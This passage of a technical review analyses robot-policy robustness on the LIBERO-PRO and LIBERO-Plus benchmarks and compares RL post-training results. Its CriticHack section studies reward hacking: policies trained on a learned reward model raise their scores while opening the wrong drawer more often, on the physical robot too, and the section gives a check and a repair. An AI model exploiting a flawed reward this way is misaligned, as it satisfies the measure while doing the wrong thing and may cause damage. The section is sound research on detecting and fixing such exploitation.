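LIBERO-PRO has five kinds of perturbation, which change the objects' appearance or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the visual environment. Only the task perturbation changes what the robot should achieve. Users can combine the other four, but Zhou and colleagues keep this one separate. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with LIBERO's usual 50 rollouts per task.

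LIBERO-Plus keeps the goal of every test task and varies the conditions around it:

| Dimension | What varies | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (up to double), position around the scene (15 to 75 degrees) or direction (2 to 10 degrees) | 1,599 |
| Robot pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 1,550 |
| Language | Longer or more roundabout instructions | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
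| Background | Textures of the room or the work surface | 1,076 |
| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images | 1,601 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a new pose for the target object | 1,525 |

Fei and colleagues generated these tasks with a program, making 500 variants for each combination of suite and dimension, or 14,000 in all. They then removed variants that all or most of their baseline policies had solved, which left 10,030. Their paper therefore reports results from both a first analysis and the filtered benchmark, which differ by a few points for most policies. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeds in 59.7% of rollouts with a changed camera in the first analysis and 56.4% on the filtered benchmark.

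### Results by dimension

The first analysis covers ten policies, and the table shows five of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once and also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The next column shows a version without the wrist camera. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens, and UniVLA learns part of its control from video.

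| | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Robot pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Language | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Light | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
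| Noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT loses 59.9 points when the arm starts in a new pose but only 4.7 when the background changes. Across all ten policies, the average drop is 62 points for camera changes, 60 for the robot's pose, 40 for noise, about 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for language and 23 for background. Four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, including the RL-trained RIPT-VLA, so these averages overrepresent that design.

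Unperturbed scores predict perturbed scores poorly. π0-FAST scores nearly 9 points below π0 without perturbations but 51 points above it when the camera changes. UniVLA performs better with new robot poses than any other policy in the study, but it almost never succeeds with a new camera view.

Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but that is hard to accept for the camera. Doubling its distance or moving it dozens of degrees around the table is a far bigger change than Factor World's 2.5 centimetres, which probably explains part of the large drop in performance when the camera moves.

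The camera test also favours policies with a second camera, because it changes only the third-person view. OpenVLA-OFT still has its usual wrist view, and without it, its success falls from 59.7% to 16.8%. The 59.7% reflects the extra view at least as much as an ability to interpret a scene from a new angle.

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to see how much the wrist view contributes. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero. With only the third-person camera black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. The researchers use this result to explain why some policies lose only about 10 points under new lighting, since lighting changes mostly affect the third-person view. But the wrist view can explain only part of this robustness, because these policies succeed far more often under new lighting than with the third-person camera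 black. They must still get useful information from the oddly lit image.

Success rates can also miss a decline in how well the robot performs a task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout in which π0.5, with the camera moved, dropped a bowl and had to pick it up again. LIBERO gives this rollout the same score as a success without the drop.

The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* reports a small test on a physical robot. The robot succeeded at picking up cookies in 66.7% of unperturbed rollouts, 46.7% of those with reworded instructions and 26.7% of those with new backgrounds. Backgrounds were among the most harmful changes on the robot, although they were the mildest on average in simulation. But the percentages are consistent with only 15 rollouts per condition, so the difference between language and background has a margin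 of error of about 34 points. The test confirms that perturbations reduce success, but it is too small to rank them.

### Objects in new places

On LIBERO-PRO, moving the objects and changing the task lowered success rates the most. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. They also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. If these are the units of LIBERO's scene files, 0.2 is eight times the bowl's maximum starting distance from its central position in the drawer task.

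π0 succeeds in 70.4% of the layout tests in LIBERO-Plus, which seems to contradict this. But those tests mix moved targets with added distractors, and Fei and colleagues found that distractors lowered π0's success rate only a little while moved targets lowered it a lot. If, for illustration, each kind made up half the tests and π0 succeeded in 90% of those with distractors, its success rate with moved targets would be about 51%. That is much worse than 70% but still far from zero, so the two suites probably also move targets by different distances.

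When Zhou and colleagues moved an object, the policies still sent the gripper to where the object had stood in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed the gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

The empty grasp needs careful interpretation because the task has no correct solution once the bottle is removed. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of stopping when an object is missing, so it might reach anyway even if it detected that the bottle was gone. Moving the bottle is a better test, since a policy that locates objects by sight can still succeed. If the gripper goes to the old position, that is stronger evidence that the policy relies on a memorized location.

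### Why a paraphrase cannot show that a policy understands language

Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop in LIBERO-Plus. This could mean that VLAs, with their pretrained language models, handle new wording well, but Fei and colleagues also considered that a policy might recognise a few keywords or hardly use the instruction. They doubted the keyword explanation because some of their rewrites replace the keywords, for example by calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

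Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so this test can't distinguish a policy that understands the instruction from one that ignores it. The next table gives the expected results for a policy that follows its instructions and for one that infers the task from the scene.

| Change to the instruction | Policy that follows instructions | Policy that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
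| Paraphrase | Still succeeds | Still succeeds |
| Blank | May fail | Still succeeds |
| Different target in the same scene | Still succeeds | Does the old task and fails |

Fei and colleagues also ran the last two tests. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the original one. For the replacement test, they kept the scenes from that suite but named another object in the instruction and changed the success criterion to match. The success rate fell nearly to zero. In the rollouts they show, the robot carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

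The replacement test is more convincing than the blank-instruction test. A blank instruction is an unusual input, and a policy might respond to it sensibly while still obeying real sentences. When the target is replaced, the robot receives a clear instruction that it could carry out, but it does something else. A semantic test therefore needs instructions that call for different actions in the same scene. LIBERO-PRO's task perturbation changes the goal in this way, whereas the language dimension of LIBERO-Plus only rewords instructions.

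Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that almost all the policies ignore language. Their own results by suite, taken from the filtered benchmark, suggest that this depends on the tasks:

| Success with reworded instructions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.5% | 99.0% | 53.2% | 87.0% |
| π0 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 39.3% | 68.4% |
| UniVLA | 83.9% | 86.9% | 45.6% | 64.2% |

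OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% without perturbations, so it must succeed at least 88% of the time on every suite. Rewording the instructions therefore lowers its success rate on LIBERO-Goal by at least 35 percentage points. If it ignored the instructions, rewording them would not affect its performance. It doesn't need the instruction to identify the task on LIBERO-Object, but the shared scene in LIBERO-Goal forces a policy to do so. OpenVLA-OFT evidently uses the instruction there, though it depends on the exact wording.

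This makes one reported result puzzling. Fei and colleagues write that blank instructions significantly degraded performance only on LIBERO-Long, yet retrieval without the instruction nearly always failed on LIBERO-Goal. Unless something in the starting state revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT with blank instructions should also have failed on most of LIBERO-Goal.

### Sensitive to paraphrase, indifferent to nonsense

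Zhou and colleagues make two claims about language that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they report that policies are severely sensitive to even minimal paraphrasing. Later, they replace an instruction with strings such as "xxx" and observe almost the same movements. It would be odd if a synonym disrupted a policy but replacing the whole instruction with gibberish had almost no effect.

Both claims can be true if they concern different tasks. The nonsense example is the salad dressing task from LIBERO-Object, where a policy can tell what to do from the scene. Sensitivity to paraphrase should appear mainly where several tasks share a scene, and LIBERO-Plus shows this pattern for all three policies in the table above.

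The same mechanism could explain both results. Fine-tuning on ten fixed sentences may teach a policy to use each sentence as a label, much like the task number in the audit's small probe. A new string matches no label, whatever it means, so the policy relies on the scene. This is enough to identify the right task on LIBERO-Object, but on LIBERO-Goal the policy has to guess. A paraphrase may also resemble the wrong label and lead the policy to attempt another task, which "xxx" is less likely to do. Running nonsense instructions on LIBERO-Goal would test this explanation. If it is right, success should fall to roughly one in ten.

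This account does not reconcile all of the paper's claims. In their results, Zhou and colleagues describe the policies' apparent stability under changed instructions as illusory, which presupposes that the policies were stable. "Severe sensitivity" and "apparent stability" can't both be right as general statements about paraphrases. In the more careful summary that accompanies their main results, they describe robustness to paraphrase as limited and varying across policies and suites.

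### Overfitting or weak generalisation

A critic can object that most of these tests lie outside the training range. If the camera never moved during fine-tuning, failure after a large move shows that the policy generalises poorly to new viewpoints, not that anyone overfitted to the benchmark. The audit also found no sign that the policies it tested had memorised LIBERO's official starting states.

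The training data also make the shortcut easy to learn. If a bowl never starts more than a few centimetres from one spot, a policy that reaches for that spot will fit the demonstrations about as well as one that looks for the bowl. A narrow dataset may therefore be most of the cause, although Zhou and colleagues' term for the result, "rote memorization", suggests a defect in the policy.

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus can still be defended. They mainly challenge the belief that a score above 90% shows an understanding of the task, and that belief is wrong whether policies fail because of overfitting or narrow training. Some of the failures also involve only objects and skills the policy had already learned. OpenVLA-OFT had learned to pick up butter in one of the original LIBERO-Object tasks, but it didn't do so in a scene where training had always asked for soup. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues'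 policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. People expect language to let a policy combine what it has learned, so "outside the training range" is a weaker excuse for these failures than for those caused by moving a camera 60 degrees.

For purely visual changes, the critic's case has become stronger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that a new viewpoint distorts the visual features a policy receives but leaves its knowledge of the task and the movements intact. Their simplest correction rescales and shifts those features:

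F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

F holds the features of an image, 2,048 numbers per patch, and ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. The vectors γ and β are the same for every image, so the method learns only 4,096 numbers and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. Training them on one demonstration per task raised π0.5's success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger correction, with 4.7 million parameters inside the image encoder, reached 90.8%.

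A correction this small could hardly have given the policy the skills to carry out the tasks, which supports the idea that it already had them. The original drop still matters, because the correction needs a demonstration under the new conditions. If a robot's camera gets knocked out of position, the robot will still fail until someone provides one. Li and colleagues tested only visual changes, so their result gives little evidence about moved objects or replaced goals.

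### Training on the perturbations

If narrow data cause the drops, more varied data should reduce them. To test this, Fei and colleagues replayed the actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes, generating 22,400 new trajectories, and kept the more than 20,000 that succeeded. This method takes little effort but can't add new movements, so the data contain no moved targets or new starting poses for the arm. They then used the data to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all four suites together.

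| Dimension | Before | After | Varied in the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes, 5 degrees from test views |
| Robot pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Language | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects only |
| Total | 67.9% | 79.5% | |

Improvement on the camera tasks accounts for about half of the rise in the total. The camera score also shows that most of these tasks are feasible from the new views, which the first analysis had not established. The 8.6-point gain on robot pose must come from something other than practice with new poses, perhaps the additional training. Fei and colleagues do not compare against equally long training on unperturbed demonstrations, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from variety and how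 much from more training.

LIBERO-Plus keeps the test textures and extra objects out of the training data and uses different light and noise settings for training and testing. The camera angles in training and testing are only 5 degrees apart, though the test spans dozens of degrees. The trained policy has therefore seen views close to those in the test, so its 92.8% success rate on the camera test mostly measures how well it handles viewpoints between familiar ones.

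Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on a different set of new viewpoints. The policy succeeded in 65.2% of rollouts when trained on the LIBERO-Plus data, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary version. That gain of about 15 points compares with 37 points on LIBERO-Plus's own camera test, although the two comparisons start from slightly different versions of the policy. Training on the suite therefore improved the policy's handling of new viewpoints in general, but by much less than one would expect from its LIBERO-Plus score. The trained policy's success rate was 88.1% for small changes of viewpoint, 65.5% for medium ones and 42.1% for large ones.

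### Comparing totals on LIBERO-Plus

By 2026, developers of new policies were aiming for high scores on LIBERO-Plus. Higham and colleagues cite total scores of 83.9% for a VLA called VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5. Whether such scores show generalisation depends on what data the policies were trained on and how their developers chose the design.

| Policy | Total | Training data | Perturbed training data |
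|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 67.9% | LIBERO | No |
| The same, trained further | 79.5% | LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus trajectories | Yes |
| EffVLA | 79.8% | DROID, then LIBERO | No |
| VLANeXt | 83.9% | Not stated with the total | Perturbations described as unseen |
| π0.5 | 85.7% | Not stated with the total | Unclear |

EffVLA is the clearest case without perturbed training data. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained its action network on DROID, a large set of physical-robot demonstrations, and then trained the whole policy on LIBERO. Its total score is about the same as OpenVLA-OFT's after training on 20,000 perturbed trajectories. The EffVLA score comes from about 1,000 rollouts, so it has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

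Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VLANeXt Family*, describe the LIBERO-Plus perturbations as unseen, which implies that VLANeXt learned from ordinary demonstrations. But they chose its design by running more than 500 experiments and keeping what worked best, first on LIBERO-Spatial and then, once scores there saturated, on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus, which makes up 23% of the test tasks. The final score is therefore not fully held out, even if VLANeXt trained on no perturbed images. The larger gains, such as a rise from 16.6% to 34.0% with a bigger action network, are too big to be luck, but the benefit of the choices that made less difference is less certain. EffVLA has the same weakness, since Sun and colleagues compared 63 configurations on LIBERO-Plus before settling on one.

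Other results give a rough check on π0.5's total of 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. Without any adaptation, π0.5 scored 48.5% on Li and colleagues' new viewpoints and between 93% and 97% on light, texture and noise. If it did no better on LIBERO-Plus's viewpoints, it would need to average about 90% on robot pose, language and layout to reach 85.7%. The highest robot-pose score in Sun and colleagues' comparison is EffVLA's 69.8%. With a similar pose score, π0.5 would need almost 100% on language and layout. Either LIBERO-Plus's viewpoints are much easier for π0.5, or the version behind the 85.7% had additional training that helped with the perturbations, and the total is hard to interpret until someone establishes which.

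The averaging method matters too, because the dimensions differ in size. The totals from Fei and colleagues match an average over test tasks:

total = sum over dimensions of (test tasks in the dimension × success rate) / 10,030

Light and background have the fewest tasks, and most policies do well on them. A plain average of the seven dimensions' success rates gives these two more weight than an average over all tasks does, so it usually comes out higher. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% averaged over tasks and 71.4% averaged over dimensions. That 1.8-point difference is as large as the gap between VLANeXt and π0.5. Sun and colleagues instead average over the four suites, which gives EffVLA 79.8%. Its average over dimensions would be 81.5%.

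With any of these methods, the four purely visual dimensions have the most influence on the total. They contain 54% of the test tasks, so a policy can raise its total considerably without handling any new movements or instructions. EffVLA and the further-trained OpenVLA-OFT have nearly equal totals, but EffVLA succeeds in 68.3% of the camera tests and 69.8% of the robot-pose tests, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 92.8% and 30.3%. EffVLA would be the safer choice for a robot that has a fixed camera and starts each job wherever the last one ended.

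## RIPT-VLA and CriticHack: training gains that did not carry over to deployment

Fei and colleagues ran ten policies on LIBERO-Plus, one of which, RIPT-VLA, had been trained with RL after learning from demonstrations. RIPT-VLA starts from OpenVLA-OFT, another of the ten, so their scores can be used to compare performance before and after RL. RL brought no visible gain in robustness, although in the pick-and-place study it had helped a great deal when the arm started in a new pose. Possible reasons include the scenes used for training, the reward, and how little room OpenVLA-OFT had left to improve.

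### How RIPT-VLA trains

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, add RL as a third stage after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. OpenVLA-OFT always outputs the same movement for the same input, whereas trial and error needs a policy that tries different ones. RIPT-VLA therefore adds a small network that predicts a spread, and draws each action at random from a distribution centred on OpenVLA-OFT's usual output. Training then repeats these steps:

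1. Choose a task and a starting state, and run the policy K times from there.
2. Give each rollout a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Compare each rollout's reward with the average of the others.
4. Discard the starting state if all K rollouts had the same outcome.
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

The comparison in step 3 replaces PPO's critic. For rollout k with reward R_k, the advantage is

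A_k = R_k − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

If seven of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1/7 and the failure has an advantage of −1. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy can learn nothing from them, so step 4 discards them.

When a policy's success rate is close to 100%, most starting states are of this kind. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time from every starting state will succeed in all eight rollouts from 78% of them (0.97⁸). The share is higher if the failures cluster in a few states. Discarding solved states concentrates training on the harder ones, as Tan and colleagues intend. But these are still LIBERO scenes with the usual camera and lighting, so they give the policy no practice with the changes that LIBERO-Plus makes.

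### Small differences on LIBERO-Plus

The table gives success rates from Fei and colleagues' first analysis. Its last column shows the difference between the two policies on the filtered benchmark.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | Difference | Difference, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 97.1% | 97.5% | +0.4 | |
| Camera | 59.7% | 58.3% | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Robot pose | 37.2% | 36.7% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
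| Language | 81.5% | 80.1% | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Light | 85.8% | 87.9% | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| Background | 92.4% | 90.4% | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Noise | 76.7% | 73.8% | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| Layout | 77.1% | 76.5% | −0.6 | 0.0 |

RIPT-VLA scores lower in six of the seven perturbed dimensions, but few of these differences are meaningful individually. The first analysis used 2,000 tasks per dimension, which gives a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points on each difference. Only the differences for noise, background and light reach that margin, and they barely do. The difference for light also changes sign on the filtered benchmark.

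The total is more informative. On the filtered benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% and RIPT-VLA 68.4%, a difference of −1.2 ± 1.3 points if the rollouts are independent. Both policies attempted the same tasks, so a paired test would probably be more sensitive. The gap would be significant if one policy succeeded where the other failed on fewer than about 37% of the tasks, which seems likely for a policy and its fine-tuned version. Even then, the result would only show that this version of RIPT-VLA is slightly less robust, because RL training with a different random seed might score a point higher.

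The scores make a useful gain in robustness unlikely, since the interval for the change in total score runs from −2.5 to +0.1 points. But RL had produced hardly any gain to carry over. Unperturbed success rose by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point if each suite had LIBERO's usual 500 rollouts. RIPT-VLA also stays within 3 points of its base policy in every dimension, while other policies differ by tens of points, so RL may have changed little about how the policy behaves. RIPT-VLA is therefore a weak example of a training gain that fails in deployment.

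### RL from a lower starting point

RL gains can persist under perturbation when the policy's initial success rate is well below the maximum. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to control a robot by writing short Python programs. The programs call 22 low-level functions, such as finding an object in the camera image or moving the gripper to a given position. The untrained model never succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning on examples generated with GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, raised success on held-out LIBERO episodes to 55.4%, and RL raised it to 73.8%.

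The model can make up to 60 requests in an episode, many of them only to look at the scene. To decide which requests should get credit for a success, Fan and colleagues trained a critic that reads exact object positions and grasp states from the simulator. The critic estimates the chance of success before each request, and the change in that estimate determines how much credit the request gets. The policy never has access to the simulator data and must rely on its cameras and text reports on what each command did.

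RL improved performance by 18.4 points on unperturbed LIBERO and by 17.6 to 21.2 points on three perturbed versions, including LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, so essentially all of the gain carried over.

In *MANY WAYS TO SUCCEED*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the VLAs π0 and π0.5 with PPO on LIBERO-Plus, ManiSkill and RoboTwin 2.0, training on some variations and testing on others. For each LIBERO suite, training used the ten original tasks and 240 perturbed versions with extra objects, moved targets or new backgrounds. Testing used different values of these changes, plus new cameras, starting poses, instructions, lighting and image noise.

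| Policy and test | Familiar, before RL | Familiar, after | Held-out, before RL | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPT-VLA, LIBERO-Plus total | 97.1% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| CaPtain-4B, LIBERO-PRO | 55.4% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 78.5% |
| π0, average of three benchmarks | 36.6% | 66.6% | 29.2% | 48.1% |
| π0.5, average of three benchmarks | 66.6% | 85.9% | 57.9% | 71.1% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus Object | 86.4% | 92.8% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
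| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus Long | 38.4% | 76.8% | 32.6% | 59.6% |

For both VLAs, the average gain in held-out conditions was about two thirds of the gain in familiar ones. π0 gained 30.0 points in familiar conditions and 18.9 in held-out ones, while π0.5, which started higher, gained 19.3 and 13.2. π0.5's held-out success rose by only 1.9 points on the Object suite, where it already succeeded in 86.4% of familiar rollouts, but by 27 points on the Long suite, where it started at 38.4%.

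These results fit the idea that a high starting score leaves RL little to improve, but they don't isolate that effect, because the Long and Object suites contain different tasks and CaPtain-4B differs from RIPT-VLA in almost every respect. For example, CaPtain-4B uses separate, pretrained vision models to locate objects, which may account for much of its robustness. It also performed poorly on benchmarks that require two-arm coordination and control of unfamiliar arms, succeeding in 22.6% of episodes on RoboTwin 2.0 and 0.8% on RoboDojo.

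### CriticHack: rewarding the wrong drawer

RIPT-VLA's reward comes from the simulator, which checks whether the task succeeded. A physical robot has no such check, so researchers increasingly use learned reward models that estimate success from camera images. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a policy trained on such a reward can succeed more often and also act on the wrong object more often.

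The main task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer out more than 2 centimetres further and doesn't complete the task. The policies are diffusion policies trained only for this task. They produce each short series of movements by refining random noise step by step.

Luo and colleagues compared several rewards. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are learned models. Robometer estimates the probability that the robot succeeded, given the instruction and eight images from the rollout, while RoboReward-8B grades the rollout from 1 to 5. The completion reward, used as a control, measures how far the middle drawer opened in the simulator. Each training run used PPO for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. Every run in the table began with the same policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts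 and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives average changes over three to five training runs, each tested on 512 simulated rollouts.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +0.137 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | +0.057 |
| Completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | +0.127 |

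The last row is a repair explained below. With three more runs for each reward, training on Robometer produced 8.3 ± 3.3 points more wrong-object failures than training on completion. The policy, task and training method were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

Among rollouts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before RL, 52% after Robometer training, and 66% after completion training. Robometer training made the robot better at opening drawers but, by this measure, no better at choosing which one to open.

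### The robot trials

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. They tested three training runs per reward, with 40 trials each, and the initial policy in 120 trials. Success required the robot to open the middle drawer by at least 6 centimetres. The full paper's appendix gives these counts, with other failures making up the rest of each 120:

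| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13 | 10 | 97 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 | 70 |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 22 | 13 | 85 |
| Trained on completion | 24 | 12 | 84 |

Wrong-object failures nearly tripled with Robometer training, from 8.3% to 24.2%, but barely changed with the re-rendered or completion rewards. Success rates alone would not reveal this difference, because they rose about as much with Robometer (from 10.8% to 17.5%) as with the re-rendered reward (to 18.3%) or the completion reward (to 20.0%).

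The evidence that Robometer training caused harm is stronger than the evidence that it helped. Success rose by 6.7 ± 9.2 points after the training, which could be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by about 16 points, with a margin of error of about 10. They were also 14.2 points more frequent with Robometer policies than with completion policies, with a margin of about 10, a comparison Luo and colleagues had chosen before the first trial.

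In this case the behaviour learned in simulation did carry over to the robot, including the unwanted behaviour. Whether the trials count as a deployment success depends on how harmful each kind of failure is. A robot that stops short of the drawer only fails to help, but one that opens the wrong drawer may also do damage.

### Why the reward model looked reliable

Robometer had seemed accurate on the initial policy's rollouts. If one picks a success and a failure at random, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time. For a success and a wrong-object failure, the figure is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were other failures, most of them easy to recognise:

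0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

The weights are the shares of wrong-object and other failures, and 0.914 is the figure for successes against other failures. So an evaluation that pools all failures mostly tests whether the model can recognise when a robot achieved little.

To predict which outcomes training will favour, Luo and colleagues use a standard result for RL with a penalty on moving away from the initial policy. At the optimum, each rollout's probability is proportional to

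old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all rollouts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32. Both successes and wrong-object failures should therefore become more common, at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though successes have the highest score.

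The rule also implies that a better initial policy is safer. If 90% of its rollouts succeeded and the rest were evenly split between the two kinds of failure, with the same scores as before, the average score would be about 0.62. Wrong-object failures would then score slightly below average and should stop becoming more frequent.

Harder optimisation can also reduce success. In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues left the diffusion policy fixed and trained only a selector that chose among 24 noise inputs. In one run, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Monitoring the success rate would have caught this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

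The most convincing support for their explanation comes from a second task, in which the robot must stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. The initial policy chooses a cube largely by position, so when it stacks the decoy, it does so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of those two outcomes. Before training, the researchers predicted that the robot would stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

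### A check and a repair

Researchers can use the same rule to check a proposed reward before RL. They run the initial policy, label its outcomes, score the rollouts with the reward and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the outcomes they could replace. This takes at most a few hundred rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was correct in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues report, seven of which they predicted in advance. On the robot's own videos, Robometer scored wrong-object failures at 0.59 on average and successes at 0.34, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

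The repair changes the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated rollout, the program moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, then renders the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then adds nothing to the score, because the images show the drawer in its original position. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement comes from the reset.

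This repair needs no labelled failures but requires a simulator that can move objects freely. The evidence comes from only two simulated tasks and one physical task, and the policies still failed in most drawer trials. It is not yet known how often the problem occurs with VLAs trained on many tasks.

### Whether RL loses useful variety

A policy could also score better in training and worse elsewhere if RL made it repeat one way of doing the task. If an obstacle then blocked that route, a policy that had learned several routes might still succeed. Li and colleagues measured how much rollouts varied by comparing those with the same starting conditions, using a method that allows for differences in speed. During RL on ManiSkill, rollouts as a whole became more alike, but successful rollouts became more varied. Over the same period, success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for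 π0.5.

They also asked how many attempts a policy needs to succeed once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 2%, this chance is 2% for one attempt and over 99% for 256. The RL policy did much better than the SFT policy when K was small, but the gap narrowed as K grew. This suggests that the SFT policy could already solve many of the situations and RL made it do so more reliably.

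The RL policy also covered more of the known solutions in a small number of attempts. This measure partly reflects its higher success rate, since a policy that succeeds more often has more chances to match different solutions. Comparing equal numbers of successful rollouts from each policy would show more clearly whether RL increased variety.

Li and colleagues developed DRIVE to test whether variety helps. It gives only successful rollouts a bonus for being unlike others from the same starting conditions. Compared with ordinary RL, DRIVE raised π0's average success by 2.7 points in familiar conditions and 5.3 in held-out ones. For π0.5, the gains were 2.3 and 2.0 points. A simpler change, letting PPO raise the probability of actions a little further in each update, brought π0.5 to 72.6% success in held-out conditions, close to DRIVE's 73.1%.

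DRIVE also did better on a physical two-arm robot, where it succeeded in 88 of 120 trials with distractors, new backgrounds or new lighting, compared with 77 for ordinary RL. The difference of 9.2 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 12. Encouraging variety may help, but these results don't show that a loss of variety was holding the policies back, and Li and colleagues found that successful rollouts became more varied.

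### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause calls for an experiment that changes one part of RL training and keeps the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Starting score near the ceiling | RL from an early and a late checkpoint of the same supervised training run |
| Narrow training scenes | RL with few or many scene variations, for the same number of rollouts |
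| Flawed reward | RL with the learned reward or with the simulator's true outcome |
| Lost variety | RL with and without a diversity bonus, compared at equal success in training conditions |

So far, only the reward comparison has a clear result, which comes from CriticHack. RIPT-VLA's reward came from the simulator, so a learned reward can't explain its scores. A high starting score and narrow training scenes are both possible explanations, but they are hard to separate on LIBERO, which is both nearly solved and narrow.

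Starting RIPT-VLA's training from a much weaker checkpoint would help show whether the original result came from the high starting score or the narrow range of scenes. The starting score would be the more likely explanation if success then rose on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and the narrow range of scenes would be more likely if it rose only on LIBERO. The experiment would also need a comparison policy trained further with supervised learning until it reached the same LIBERO score, since almost any further training of a weak policy might improve its performance under perturbation.

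DRIVE's published averages don't provide the table's comparison for variety, because DRIVE also did better in familiar conditions. Testing an earlier DRIVE checkpoint that matched ordinary RL's success in those conditions would show whether the bonus gives any extra robustness.

### Validation loss as a guide to success

Imitation learning can have a similar problem when developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. To compute this loss, they often set aside some demonstrations during supervised training and measure the average error between the policy's actions and the person's. Validation loss is a tempting way to choose a checkpoint because it is quick to compute and needs no robot.

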